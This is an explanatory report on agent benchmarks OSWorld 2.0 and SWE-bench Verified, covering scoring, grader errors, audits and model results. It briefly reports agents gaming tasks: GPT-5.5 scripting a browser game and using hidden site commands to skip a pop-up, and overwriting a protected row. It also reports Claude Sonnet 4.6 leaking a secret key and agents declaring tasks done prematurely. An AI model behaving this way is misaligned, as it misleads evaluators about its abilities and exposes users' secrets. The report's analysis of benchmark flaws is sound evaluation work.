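This run earned 0.76 because the agent made mistakes about the location used for the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. An accounts department might well return a claim with these errors. The run adds 0.76 of a task to the partial score and nothing to the binary score.

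### Copied websites and a simulated user

The inbox, bank and expense system are copies that evaluators host themselves. The 31 sites have names like MailHub and VaultBank, partly so that an agent doesn't go to the real Gmail instead. Before a run, a setup program loads each site with the right messages and records. Afterwards, the grader reads the site's final data and any files the agent uploaded. The agent can still use the open web for research.

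Hosting the sites also lets the researchers send messages during a run. In the purchase-order task, a manager posts spending rules in a chat channel and later raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved vendor. An agent that read the channel only once would follow the old rules and fill in the form incorrectly.

The simulated user is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answers the agent's questions using only a fixed set of facts about the task. In a visa application, for example, the user's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the program costs $18,000. One agent filled in nine questionnaires, noticed the shortfall and asked for a new certificate. It then pointed out that the new file was in a hidden folder and had the same account number and deposit date as the first, and asked again. The researchers checked the simulated user's replies at 20 points in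 each of 20 tasks and found all of them reasonable.

### Judge models and quality checks

Programs do most of the grading. Judge models assess things like whether an email suits its context, using yes-or-no checklists rather than assigning a score. Their checks account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task. In a validation test, the standard judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with human annotators on 98.5% of the checkpoints. A wrong verdict removes little partial credit, but it can make an otherwise complete task count as a failure. If a task had three checkpoints graded by the judge and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be about 4% (1 − 0.985³).

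Every task went through three stages of checking:

1. A coding agent wrote tests for the grading program, covering the expected ways of solving the task.
2. Two people independently completed the task and checked that it was solvable and that the checkpoints matched its purpose.
3. Several leading AI agents attempted the task, which exposed solutions and loopholes the task's writer had not foreseen.

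In a typical loophole, a task asks for the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the stops, so a driving route would also pass.

These checks did not remove every fault. The agent in the visa example lost some credit because of a problem in how the grader standardized answers. GPT-5.5 later labelled the runs of four models, and people verified the labels. Depending on the model, 31% to 43% of runs were marked as having a possible mismatch between the agent's work and what the environment or grader recorded. This label also covers expired sessions and missing files, and it doesn't mean that the score was wrong, but rates this high suggest that the benchmark caused some of the failures.

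### First results

In the first experiments, each agent received screenshots and could take up to 500 steps. Some agents could issue several commands in one step ("batched"), and others only one.

| Model | Binary score | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% | $33.60 |
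| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% | $2.40 |

The fourth column is calculated from the two scores. A completed task earns 1, so if u is the average credit on Claude Opus 4.8's unfinished tasks, then 0.548 = 0.206 × 1 + 0.794 × u, and u is about 0.43. GPT-5.5's average credit on its unfinished tasks was almost as high. Opus 4.8 has the higher partial-credit score mostly because it completed more tasks.

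More steps did not help every agent. GPT-5.5's binary score was 13% whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps, according to the leaderboard for *OSWorld 2.0* kept by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark. When Claude Opus 4.7 issued one command at a time, its binary score rose from 4.6% with 150 steps to 13.0% with 300, but only to 13.9% with 500. Its partial score rose another 9 points between 300 and 500 steps, so the extra steps mostly improved its work on tasks it still failed to complete.

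### Why the successes must be concentrated

Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks while earning only 54.8% of the available credit, which may seem odd. If every task had 27 equally weighted checkpoints and the agent had a 54.8% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of completing a task would be 0.548²⁷, or about one in 11 million. To complete 20.6% of tasks with checkpoints still independent and equally weighted, it would need a 94.3% chance of meeting each one, and its partial score would also be about 94%.

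So the checkpoints are far from independent, and the successes are concentrated in certain tasks. Some tasks probably suit the agent from beginning to end. One correct decision can also settle several checkpoints. For example, an agent that opens the right receipt gets the date, the amount and the hotel right. Tasks vary in how many checkpoints they have, but this doesn't change the conclusion much, because even a task with five would have a 5% chance of completion if the checkpoints were independent.

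A partial score of 54.8% therefore doesn't mean that the agent gets about half of every task right.

### Where agents failed

Completion rates fall as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that should take a person less than 45 minutes, 19% of those that take 45 to 90 minutes, and 17% of those that take 90 to 137 minutes. It completed only one of the 21 tasks in the next group and none of the 17 that take 163 minutes or more. Claude Opus 4.7's results were nearly the same. Even among the tasks that a person should finish in under half an hour, 44% had an average partial score below 30% across five models.

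The researchers also tagged each task with the challenges it contains. Most tasks have several tags.

| Challenge | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7, partial / binary | GPT-5.5, partial / binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information the instruction leaves out | 43 | 50.4% / 18.6% | 47.3% / 14.0% |
| Keeping many items consistent | 43 | 52.5% / 11.6% | 50.6% / 14.0% |
| Resolving conflicting information | 39 | 48.0% / 15.4% | 51.4% / 20.5% |
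| Reacting to messages that arrive during the task | 10 | 45.1% / 30.0% | 46.2% / 30.0% |
| Combining several sources | 46 | 52.9% / 13.0% | 52.4% / 13.0% |
| Placing or aligning things precisely | 45 | 43.9% / 13.3% | 51.2% / 11.1% |
| Editing images, audio, video or 3D models | 30 | 44.0% / 13.3% | 47.0% / 6.7% |
| Following a tutorial or template | 22 | 43.2% / 9.1% | 37.5% / 9.1% |
| Acting on a screen that keeps changing | 6 | 36.1% / 33.3% | 57.8% / 50.0% |
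| Noticing a problem and asking the user | 6 | 52.0% / 16.7% | 43.1% / 16.7% |

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that agents are weakest at recovering and keeping track of hidden information, which covers the first four rows. The scores don't show this clearly. Both models had lower partial scores on tasks with tutorials than in any of those four rows, and they completed three of the ten tasks with new messages, about twice their overall rate. Individual runs are better evidence, since the researchers labelled whether an agent reached a challenge and failed because of it. In the purchase-order task, for instance, Opus 4.7 kept the form intact but missed a late approval, and GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row.

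The runs also show how GPT-5.5 scored so high on tasks with changing screens. It passed one, a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, by adding a script to the page that read the pixels and pressed the keys. In another, the agent has to close a pop-up that moves around a hotel booking site. After many failed clicks, GPT-5.5 searched the site's code for hidden commands and used them to open the checkout page. It got full marks, but neither success shows that it can react to a moving screen.

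Agents also often failed to check their work. In 83% of GPT-5.5's runs and 80% of Opus 4.7's, the agent stopped or declared the task done while something still needed doing or checking. Every model spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from or repairing mistakes. The paper's claim that basic control of the interface was not the problem holds better for GPT-5.5 than for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 misread the screen or had trouble using the information on it in 46% of its runs, compared with 20% for GPT-5.5.

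### Later scores and what they measure

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 but no binary score. The result covers only the "offline" subset of tasks, which work without internet access, from a revised version of the benchmark released in August. It is not equivalent to the 72.36% that people scored on the original OSWorld, which is the share of tasks they completed in full.

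Claude Opus 5 tops Snorkel's leaderboard with a binary score of 44.33% and a partial score of 77.67%. A second entry for the same model at the same effort setting has scores of 31.43% and 68.31%, with no explanation for the difference. Steel.dev identifies the lower pair as Snorkel's own run. The higher binary score can't come from a single run on all 108 tasks, because 47 completed tasks would give 43.52% and 48 would give 44.44%. It matches 43 out of 97, so some tasks may be missing from that result.

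Anthropic tested its models on the August tasks with later corrections, including fixes for setup and grading problems it had reported to the benchmark's makers. It averaged five runs and warns that the results are not directly comparable with those from earlier releases.

| Model | Tasks | Partial score | Binary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August release, further corrected | 77.9% | 41.7% |
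| Claude Opus 5 | August release, further corrected | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Top leaderboard entry, release not stated | 77.67% | 44.33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lower leaderboard entry, release not stated | 68.31% | 31.43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | August release, offline subset | 72.6% | Not published |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | August release, offline subset | 70.5% | Not published |
| Claude Opus 5 | August release, offline subset | 70.2% | Not published |
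| Gemini 4 Argon | August release, offline subset, best of three runs | 69.2% | Not published |

The fairest available comparison between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 uses the offline subset, where Astra leads by 2.4 points. Opus 5's own partial scores in the table differ by more than 9 points. OpenAI's 72.6% for Astra is far above the leaderboard's 44.33% for Opus 5 but below Opus 5's 77.67%, so the apparent ranking depends on which Opus 5 score is used.

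Astra's binary score was probably around a third. Among systems with both scores published, those with partial scores of 68% to 74% completed 28% to 39% of the tasks, though none of those results is known to be for the offline subset.

The best agents have clearly improved since June, when the top binary score was 20.6%, but part of the rise comes from corrected tasks. Steel.dev lists Anthropic's earlier partial score for Opus 5 as 70.6%, and the model gained almost 5 points after the corrections. The gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is much larger, at about 20 points.

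Scores also still depend on the step budget. *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), published by Yutori, a company that makes computer-use agents, reports that Yutori's Navigator n2 had a partial score of 45.5% with 150 steps, 62.0% with 300 and 65.2% with 500.

### Choosing between the two scores

Epoch AI charts the binary score, while Steel.dev ranks systems by the partial score because it separates them better. The two scores can rank systems differently. Sai, an agent from the company Simular, has a partial score of 73.0% and a binary score of 28.25%, according to Steel.dev. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 has a lower partial score (66.9%) but completed more of the tasks (32.0%).

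The binary score is the relevant one for someone who wants to hand over a task and not check the result. A small formatting error can lower it as much as a wrong payment. It also changes slowly and in jumps, because each task counts for almost a full percentage point. Partial scores are more useful to researchers who want to know whether a new training method helps, or where in a workflow agents go wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned for longer, its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, while its binary score fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

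A partial score does not measure the share of work that an agent saves, because it leaves out the time someone needs to find and correct the mistakes. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. It earned 0.35 for a model that looked plausible but had the wrong cylinder diameter and slots, so a workshop could not use it. Someone who receives an expense claim that scored 0.76 may have to go through all the receipts again to find the mistakes.

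The binary score is also the better basis for comparing costs. In the first experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $351 per completed task ($72.40 ÷ 0.206), compared with $196 for GPT-5.5 and $185 for Opus 4.7. Simular reports a cost of $15.70 per attempt for Sai, or about $56 per completed task. These figures exclude the cost of checking which tasks the agent completed.

An agent can complete a task and still cause harm that neither score reflects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks on a machine-learning project while uploading code that contained a secret access key, which it had seen in the file earlier in the run. One of the benchmark's eight safety checks caught the leak, but the researchers report those checks separately, so the run still counts as a success.

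## Repairing code until the project's tests pass: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 short tasks, each of which an agent either passes or fails. In each task, the agent changes the code of a real open-source project, usually to fix a bug, and the grader runs tests that the project's own programmers wrote.

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project has a repository, which holds its code and a record of every change. Anyone who finds a fault or wants a new feature can post an issue, a written report that others can comment on. To resolve the issue, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes. If the project's maintainers approve the changes, they merge them into the repository. Most projects also have unit tests, each of which checks one small part of the code. When a pull request repairs a fault, a careful programmer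 includes new tests that will fail if the fault returns.

Each SWE-bench task comes from a past pull request. The agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was just before the pull request. The grader then runs the pull request's tests on the agent's code.

### One repair, from bug report to grade

In one SWE-bench Verified task, a user reports that `kernS`, a function in the Python algebra library SymPy, crashes on `(2*x)/(x-1)`. SymPy normally rearranges expressions as soon as it reads them, so `2*(x + y)` becomes `2*x + 2*y`. `kernS` reads an expression from text and is meant to keep the brackets as they are. The issue is only a few lines long and contains the example, the line of code where the crash happens, and Python's error message about using the variable `kern` before it has a value.

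An agent can run the example to reproduce the crash and then open the function. `kernS` protects brackets by inserting a placeholder wherever an opening bracket follows a multiplication or minus sign, and it stores the placeholder's name in `kern`. The expression in the issue has no such bracket, so the function never assigns a value to `kern`. The older SymPy code still checks whether the text contains `kern`, and Python stops with an error.

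The current SymPy code makes this check only when there is a placeholder. Written as a patch, which lists the lines to remove (-) and to add (+), the change looks like this:

```
         s = s.replace(' ', kern)
-    hit = kern in s
+        hit = kern in s
+    else:
+        hit = False
```

The agent doesn't have to find this exact solution. It could leave out the last two lines, for instance, because `hit` is already `False` at the start of the function.

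The human repair, known as the gold patch, came with a new check that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns `2*x/(x-1)`. The test containing this check fails on the old code and passes after the repair, so it belongs to a group called FAIL_TO_PASS. A second group, PASS_TO_PASS, tests behaviour that already worked, to catch repairs that break it. For example, a careless agent might delete the faulty line, which would stop the crash but leave the placeholder in the expression returned by `kernS("2*(x + y)")`.

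The agent gets credit for a task only if every test in both groups passes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. The grader can therefore miss damage to other parts of the project.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a typical set-up. The agent works in an isolated Linux container, where it can run commands and edit files but has no internet access. Epoch AI also deletes the repository's later history, which contains the human repair. In the prompt, Epoch AI tells the agent not to change the tests. Without this instruction, an agent might rename a function and update the tests to match, as a programmer normally would, and then fail because the grader's copy of the tests still uses the old name.

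### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original benchmark, *SWE-bench*, largely automatically. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests for each one before and after applying the human repair. A pull request became a task only if the software installed and ran properly and the repair made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

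On average, a task has about 438,000 lines of code in 3,000 files, a 195-word issue, and a gold patch that changes 33 lines. The agent therefore has to find a very small part of a large program to change. Half of the tasks have at least 51 tests of existing behaviour.

At first, the best model, Claude 2, solved only 1.96% of the tasks, partly because models were not yet working as agents. BM25, the word-matching search method, selected files that resembled the issue, and the model had to write a patch from them in one attempt, without running any code. When the model could receive up to 27,000 tokens, the search found none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the tasks.

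Claude 2 solved only 4.8% of the tasks even when Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the human developers had changed, so poor search was not the only problem. In one task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, a model called SWE-Llama edited the right function but wrote it as if an optional setting were always on. The code failed a test that ran with the setting off.

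### A warning message that nobody could guess

Some of the tasks were unfair to any agent. In one from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user noticed that a function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. It isn't clear from the question whether this is a bug. If it is, the obvious fix is to make the setting work.

The maintainers decided to retire the setting instead. Their test passes only if the software issues a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature will be removed, whenever someone uses `copy`. The warning must also match specific wording that includes two version numbers. The maintainers agreed on this wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent never sees. An agent would fail if it made the setting work, or if it retired the setting but worded the warning differently.

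OpenAI found three common faults in the original tasks. The tests were often too specific, or even unrelated to the issue. Many issues were too vague to show what the problem was or how to solve it. The software was sometimes so hard to set up that tests failed whatever the agent did. All three faults caused valid fixes to be rejected, so the benchmark understated models' abilities. OpenAI and the benchmark's makers addressed the set-up problem by running every task in a ready-made container, but addressing the other two required people to read the tasks.

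### The 2024 filtering

OpenAI hired 93 software developers with Python experience to examine 1,699 tasks, about three quarters of the original set, chosen at random. Applicants had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's own engineers had carefully labelled. The developers did not have to know the projects already, but had time to become familiar with them.

Three developers reviewed each task independently, each giving it two marks from 0 to 3, one for how unclear the issue was and one for how likely the FAIL_TO_PASS tests were to reject valid solutions. A mark of 0 or 1 meant a minor problem at most, and 2 or 3 meant a severe one. The developers also estimated how long the repair would take and could report other serious faults, such as a test that was easy to cheat.

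OpenAI then used the worst of the three marks for each task, so a single developer could eliminate it. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an unclear issue and 61.1% had tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other serious faults. At least 31% must have had both an unclear issue and such tests, because 38.3 + 61.1 − 68.3 = 31.1.

OpenAI acknowledges that this method probably removed many sound tasks. For example, if each of the three developers independently had a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound task, about half of the sound tasks would be lost (1 − 0.8³ = 49%). OpenAI accepted this to be more confident in the roughly 540 tasks that remained. It then selected 500 of them, keeping as many as possible of those that would take over an hour and choosing the rest at random.

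The `kernS` task received the best mark, 0, on both criteria. The issue includes an example that reproduces the crash, and the test checks that same example, so any correct repair should pass. However, a bad repair that handled only this expression might also pass. The two marks measured whether the tests were unfair to good solutions, and only the optional comments covered tests that accepted bad ones. OpenAI's own audit in 2026 found that the filtering had also missed many unfair tests.

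### What the 500 tasks contain

All 500 tasks come from the same twelve Python projects as before, and nearly half come from Django, a framework for building websites. Brand and Denain (2025) calculate in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, that the five largest projects supply over 80% of the tasks and the five smallest only about 8%. An agent that is good at Django would hardly lose any points for being bad at seaborn, a plotting library.

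Most of the repairs are small. The table shows the number of tasks in each time band and the average size of the human repairs. The task counts come from *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a results page from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models.

| Estimated time for a developer | Tasks | Share | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 52% | 14 |
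| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 1% | Not reported |

Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, new features 9%, and refactoring 4% (reorganizing code without changing what it does). Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and some are about twelve years old.

The time estimates may be too low. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers carry out six of the repairs. Four of these were estimated to take under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain warn that six tasks are too few for strong conclusions. The estimates also assume an engineer who already knows the project, and nobody reported how well these engineers knew the projects. The estimates still seem useful for ranking the tasks, since the repairs with longer estimates also change more lines.

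### Why clear issues are easier issues

Before filtering, 22.2% of the tasks had an estimated time of over an hour. Afterwards, only 9% did, even though OpenAI had kept as many of these long tasks as it could. Of the 1,699 original tasks, about 377 were long, and 45 of those (12%) are in the final set. About 37% of the roughly 1,320 shorter tasks passed the filter, so a shorter task was about three times as likely to pass as a long one.

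This is to be expected, because a larger change involves more decisions and an issue rarely specifies all of them. The human developers made those decisions in their own way and wrote tests to match, so annotators had more reasons to object. Brand and Denain add that the automatic selection already favoured small, isolated faults, because it required a merged pull request with its own tests. They also note that some issues removed as unclear might have been solvable with more context. A programmer at work would ask a colleague for that context, which a SWE-bench agent can't do.

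GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the filtered one. OpenAI accepts that easier tasks may explain part of the increase, but argues that they don't explain all of it, because scores also rose among tasks with similar time estimates. This is good evidence that the filtering removed impossible tasks, but it doesn't show that the remaining tasks are as demanding as ordinary work. The annotators estimated how long each task would take assuming it had no faults, so their estimates leave out the time needed to work out what a vague request means. Tasks in the same time band can differ greatly in how vague they are, and the filter removed the vaguer ones.

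### Fixes suggested in the issue

Some issues include a suggested repair, and researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw. In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan and colleagues examined 251 patches that had passed the original benchmark's tests. They attributed some of these successes to "solution leakage", where the issue contained the solution, and others to weak tests.

Brand and Denain reject the first criticism. They point out that users of open-source software often suggest a fix when they report a bug, and that many projects' bug-report forms ask for one. Their example is a SymPy issue that suggests a slightly different fix from the one the maintainers eventually merged. An agent that receives such an issue has the same information a maintainer would have.

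It is realistic for a bug report to suggest a repair, but that doesn't settle how difficult the tasks are. An agent that follows a good suggestion still has to find the right place in the code, check that the suggestion works and avoid breaking anything, but it hasn't shown that it can diagnose the fault. A company whose customers report only that "the page won't load" should therefore expect an agent to do worse than its benchmark score. Separate scores for tasks with and without a suggested repair would show how much the suggestions matter.

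### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, GPT-4o scored 33.2% with the best of the open-source scaffolds that OpenAI tried. By June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 62.3%, or 70.2% with a custom scaffold. Progress then slowed, and the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026.

At that point OpenAI stopped reporting the score because it had found unfair tests among the remaining tasks and signs that leading models had memorised some of the human repairs. Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July. By then, model announcements and sales presentations regularly included the SWE-bench Verified score. Ganhotra also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which benchmark scores were a routine factor in choosing a model.

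Scores kept rising after OpenAI stopped reporting them. The table shows results from Vals AI, which tested each model with the same minimal scaffold, whose only tool is a command line. The benchmark's makers use the same scaffold to compare models on equal terms on the SWE-bench website.

| Model | All 500 tasks | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% |
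| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% | 90% | 79% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August 2026 version) | 96.4% | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

Claude Opus 5 solved 140 more tasks than GPT-5. About 84 of these were in the largest band, tasks estimated to take 15 minutes to an hour, and about 27 were in each of the bands on either side. GPT-5 did much worse on long tasks than on short ones, but estimated time hardly affected the results of the best models in the table. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved every task rated at over an hour.

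The top three models solved 485, 482 and 481 tasks, so their order means very little. Their costs differ much more, with DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.10 per task and Claude Opus 5 at $1.29. Scores this high are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that many tasks have tests that reject correct repairs, unless the models used guesswork or memorization to meet requirements that the issue leaves out.

Vals AI now considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models, so its list of results, last updated on September 1, 2026, doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Developers have moved on to harder tests. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), the coding company Cognition's November announcement of a new model, compares eight models on five benchmarks, none of which is SWE-bench Verified. The best score on FrontierCode 2.0, one of the five, was 47.3%.

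### What a high score requires

To score well, an agent has to understand a bug report, find the few relevant lines in a large program, work out what is wrong, and fix it without breaking what the tests cover. It also has to be good at using tools to search, edit and run code. Programmers rely on these skills when they ask a coding assistant to fix a bug, and the tasks are much closer to real work than the self-contained puzzles of older coding benchmarks.

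The score gives little information about how well an agent builds something new, since only 9% of the tasks add a feature. It gives none about how the agent handles programming languages other than Python, or whether it asks sensible questions when a request is vague. The tests also don't check whether the code is readable or efficient, or whether maintainers would merge it. In the first experiments, Jimenez and colleagues found that models tended to solve the exact problem with little regard for the project's style, while human developers often improved the surrounding code and prevented related faults.

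Larger changes remain difficult. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested agents on 100 requests written by practising engineers, covering 87 projects and 11 languages. The median reference solution changes 471 lines, compared with an average of 5 to 14 for most tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 67.3%, even though the grader gives partial credit. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. Pigott chose the tasks because current models found them hard, so the result doesn't show how agents do on a typical large change. It does show that saturation on small repairs has not carried over to all larger ones.

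In 2025, Brand and Denain wrote that saturating SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium bugs in Python projects on their own. That seems right for well-described bugs in popular open-source projects. The evidence is weaker for a company's private code, because models have probably been trained on all twelve of the benchmark's projects and some of the fixes.

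## Ambiguous tasks and graders that judge wrongly

An agent can fail a task after doing good work, and it can pass a task after doing bad work. Three different faults in a benchmark cause this:

- An ambiguous instruction has several reasonable readings, but the grader accepts only some of them. An agent that chooses another reading fails, which makes the score too low.
- A false rejection, where the instruction is clear but the grader fails correct work, also makes the score too low.
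- A false acceptance, where the grader passes bad work, makes the score too high.

Ambiguity and false rejection are easy to confuse because an agent that acted reasonably can fail from either. One way to separate them is to show the instruction to an expert. If the expert can't tell what the user wants, someone has to rewrite the instruction or change the grader to accept more results; otherwise, the grader's error needs fixing.

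Errors in opposite directions can hide each other. Suppose an agent does a share p of the tasks properly, and the grader rejects a share r of its good work and accepts a share a of its bad work. Then:

score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Suppose an agent does 70% of tasks properly, and the grader rejects 10% of good results and accepts 20% of bad ones. The score is 63% + 6% = 69%, which is close to the true rate because the 7 good results the grader rejects in every 100 tasks nearly cancel the 6 bad ones it accepts. An agent that does 95% of the tasks properly gets 86.5% from the same grader. As agents improve, false rejections affect the score more and false acceptances affect it less, because fewer of the agents' results are bad.

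### Instructions with several readings

One OSWorld task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" to the right on slide 3, to the center on slide 4 and to the left on slide 5. "Align" could refer to the text inside the box or to the position of the box on the slide. On two of the slides, several boxes also form a single group, so "the first textbox" could mean the top box or every box in the group. Of the two people who reviewed the benchmark for Epoch AI, one considered the task fatally ambiguous. The other thought the best guess was to align the text in the top box only, which is the result the grader accepts. An agent that moved the boxes instead would fail, although it would have shown that it can operate the program.

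In another task, the agent has to join two CSV files (plain-text tables), but the instruction doesn't specify what to do with their header rows. If both files start with the column names "name" and "price", for example, the agent could drop the second header to get one clean table, or keep every line of both files, which repeats the column names in the middle. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the announcement of the July 2025 repair, explains that the grader now has to give full marks for any valid way of joining the files. The instruction is still as vague as before. This kind of repair works only if someone can list all the valid results.

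Some requests are unclear in other ways. One user wants to switch off Bluetooth on a computer where it is already unavailable. The agent could reasonably report success, because Bluetooth is off, or report that the task is impossible. Another wants a list of unseen films from the "IMDB Top 30 list", and Epoch AI could not find a list that clearly fits the name. A third complains that Chrome always opens a certain website and asks, "What should I do?" Taken literally, this is a request for advice, but the agent has to change something on the computer to pass.

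### Guessing what the user means

Epoch AI points out that vague requests are realistic and that a good assistant should be able to make a reasonable guess. Its reviewers also noticed that people who knew the usual conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to find a task fatally ambiguous. Some apparent ambiguity therefore comes from the reader's lack of knowledge. Someone who edits presentations every day will probably take "align" to mean aligning the text, since the alignment buttons usually do that.

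The same review nevertheless treats guessing intent as a separate skill from using a computer. An agent that can operate every program in OSWorld may still fail because it makes a reasonable but wrong guess. The reviewers were surprised by how often working out what the instruction meant was by far the hardest part of a task.

Guessing the intent of an ambiguous task takes skill when knowledge makes one reading more likely than the others, but only luck when the readings are equally likely. A human assistant who was unsure would ask, but the original OSWorld gives the agent nobody to ask. OSWorld's score therefore combines the ability to operate a computer, knowledge of office conventions and some luck. That is acceptable for someone choosing a general assistant, but misleading for someone who will give exact instructions and only wants to know whether the agent can carry them out.

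Nobody knows how many tasks are ambiguous. Epoch AI suggests an upper limit of 28%, because people completed 72% of the original tasks. The true share could be higher, since people can guess correctly on an ambiguous task, or lower, since XLANG Lab has clarified many instructions since that trial.

### Correct work that OSWorld's graders rejected

In one OSWorld task, the user wants to see rental cars available at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The grader also requires a pickup and return time of 12 p.m., which the user never mentioned. An agent that chooses 10 a.m. fails even though it did what the user asked.

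In another task, the user wants double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. Selecting both paragraphs at once also changes the spacing of the empty line, while selecting them one at a time does not. Both methods are correct, and XLANG Lab gives this as an example of a grader whose stored result was too limited. The graders also rejected spreadsheet formulas that were written differently from the stored ones but did the same thing.

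Sometimes the stored answer is wrong. One task is to fill any empty cells in a table with the average and then find the "medium price", which probably means the median. Epoch AI calculated 25.27, but the stored answer is 24.93, so an agent that gives the correct number fails.

Graders that inspect live websites can also stop working when the sites change. Zhu and colleagues found that such changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, and they estimate that this lowered the section score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the estimate implies that UI-TARS did all the broken tasks correctly, so it is best read as an upper limit.

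XLANG Lab's ten-person team dealt with about 300 reported problems in the 2025 repair. Epoch AI later reviewed the benchmark and still found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, or roughly 36 of 361, a rate it considers normal for an AI benchmark. The errors include wrong stored answers, very unclear instructions, and graders that are too strict or too lax. When the best verified system reached 90.2% in August 2026, faulty tasks could therefore have accounted for many of its remaining failures. The 10% error rate doesn't limit fair scores to 90%, however, because a lax grader makes a task easier.

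### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

False rejections are best documented for SWE-bench Verified. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82, even though filtering in 2024 was supposed to remove such tasks.

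About 49 of the tasks had what OpenAI calls narrow tests, which require details of the human repair that a correct solution doesn't need. One comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in software. A user reports that pyreverse ignores type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. For the code `a: str = None`, the user would like the diagram to show `a : String`.

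The human developers solved this partly by writing a new function called `get_annotation`. Their tests import that function by name, but the name does not appear in the issue. If an agent puts the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, the diagrams may be correct, but Python stops with an import error before it runs any of the tests in the file.

About 26 tasks had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the issue doesn't request. One of these tasks concerns `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, a SymPy function that looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user correctly reports that `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` leaves out the answer 0. Both 17² and 0⁵ leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17.

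The human pull request fixed the missing 0 and two other reported problems, and extended the function to values of p that are not prime. Its tests cover all these changes, but the SWE-bench task includes only the report about the missing 0. OpenAI found that models often fixed the fault described in the task correctly but failed the tests for the other problems. The remaining seven or so faulty tasks had other defects.

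In a later audit, OpenAI renamed wide tests "underspecified prompts", which puts the fault in the instruction instead of the grader. Either name fits, because adding the two missing reports to the task would make the tests fair. The SymPy case still differs from the textbox on the slide, because an agent that reads the issue has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

### A fair limit near 84%

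The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. If no agent could pass any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%.

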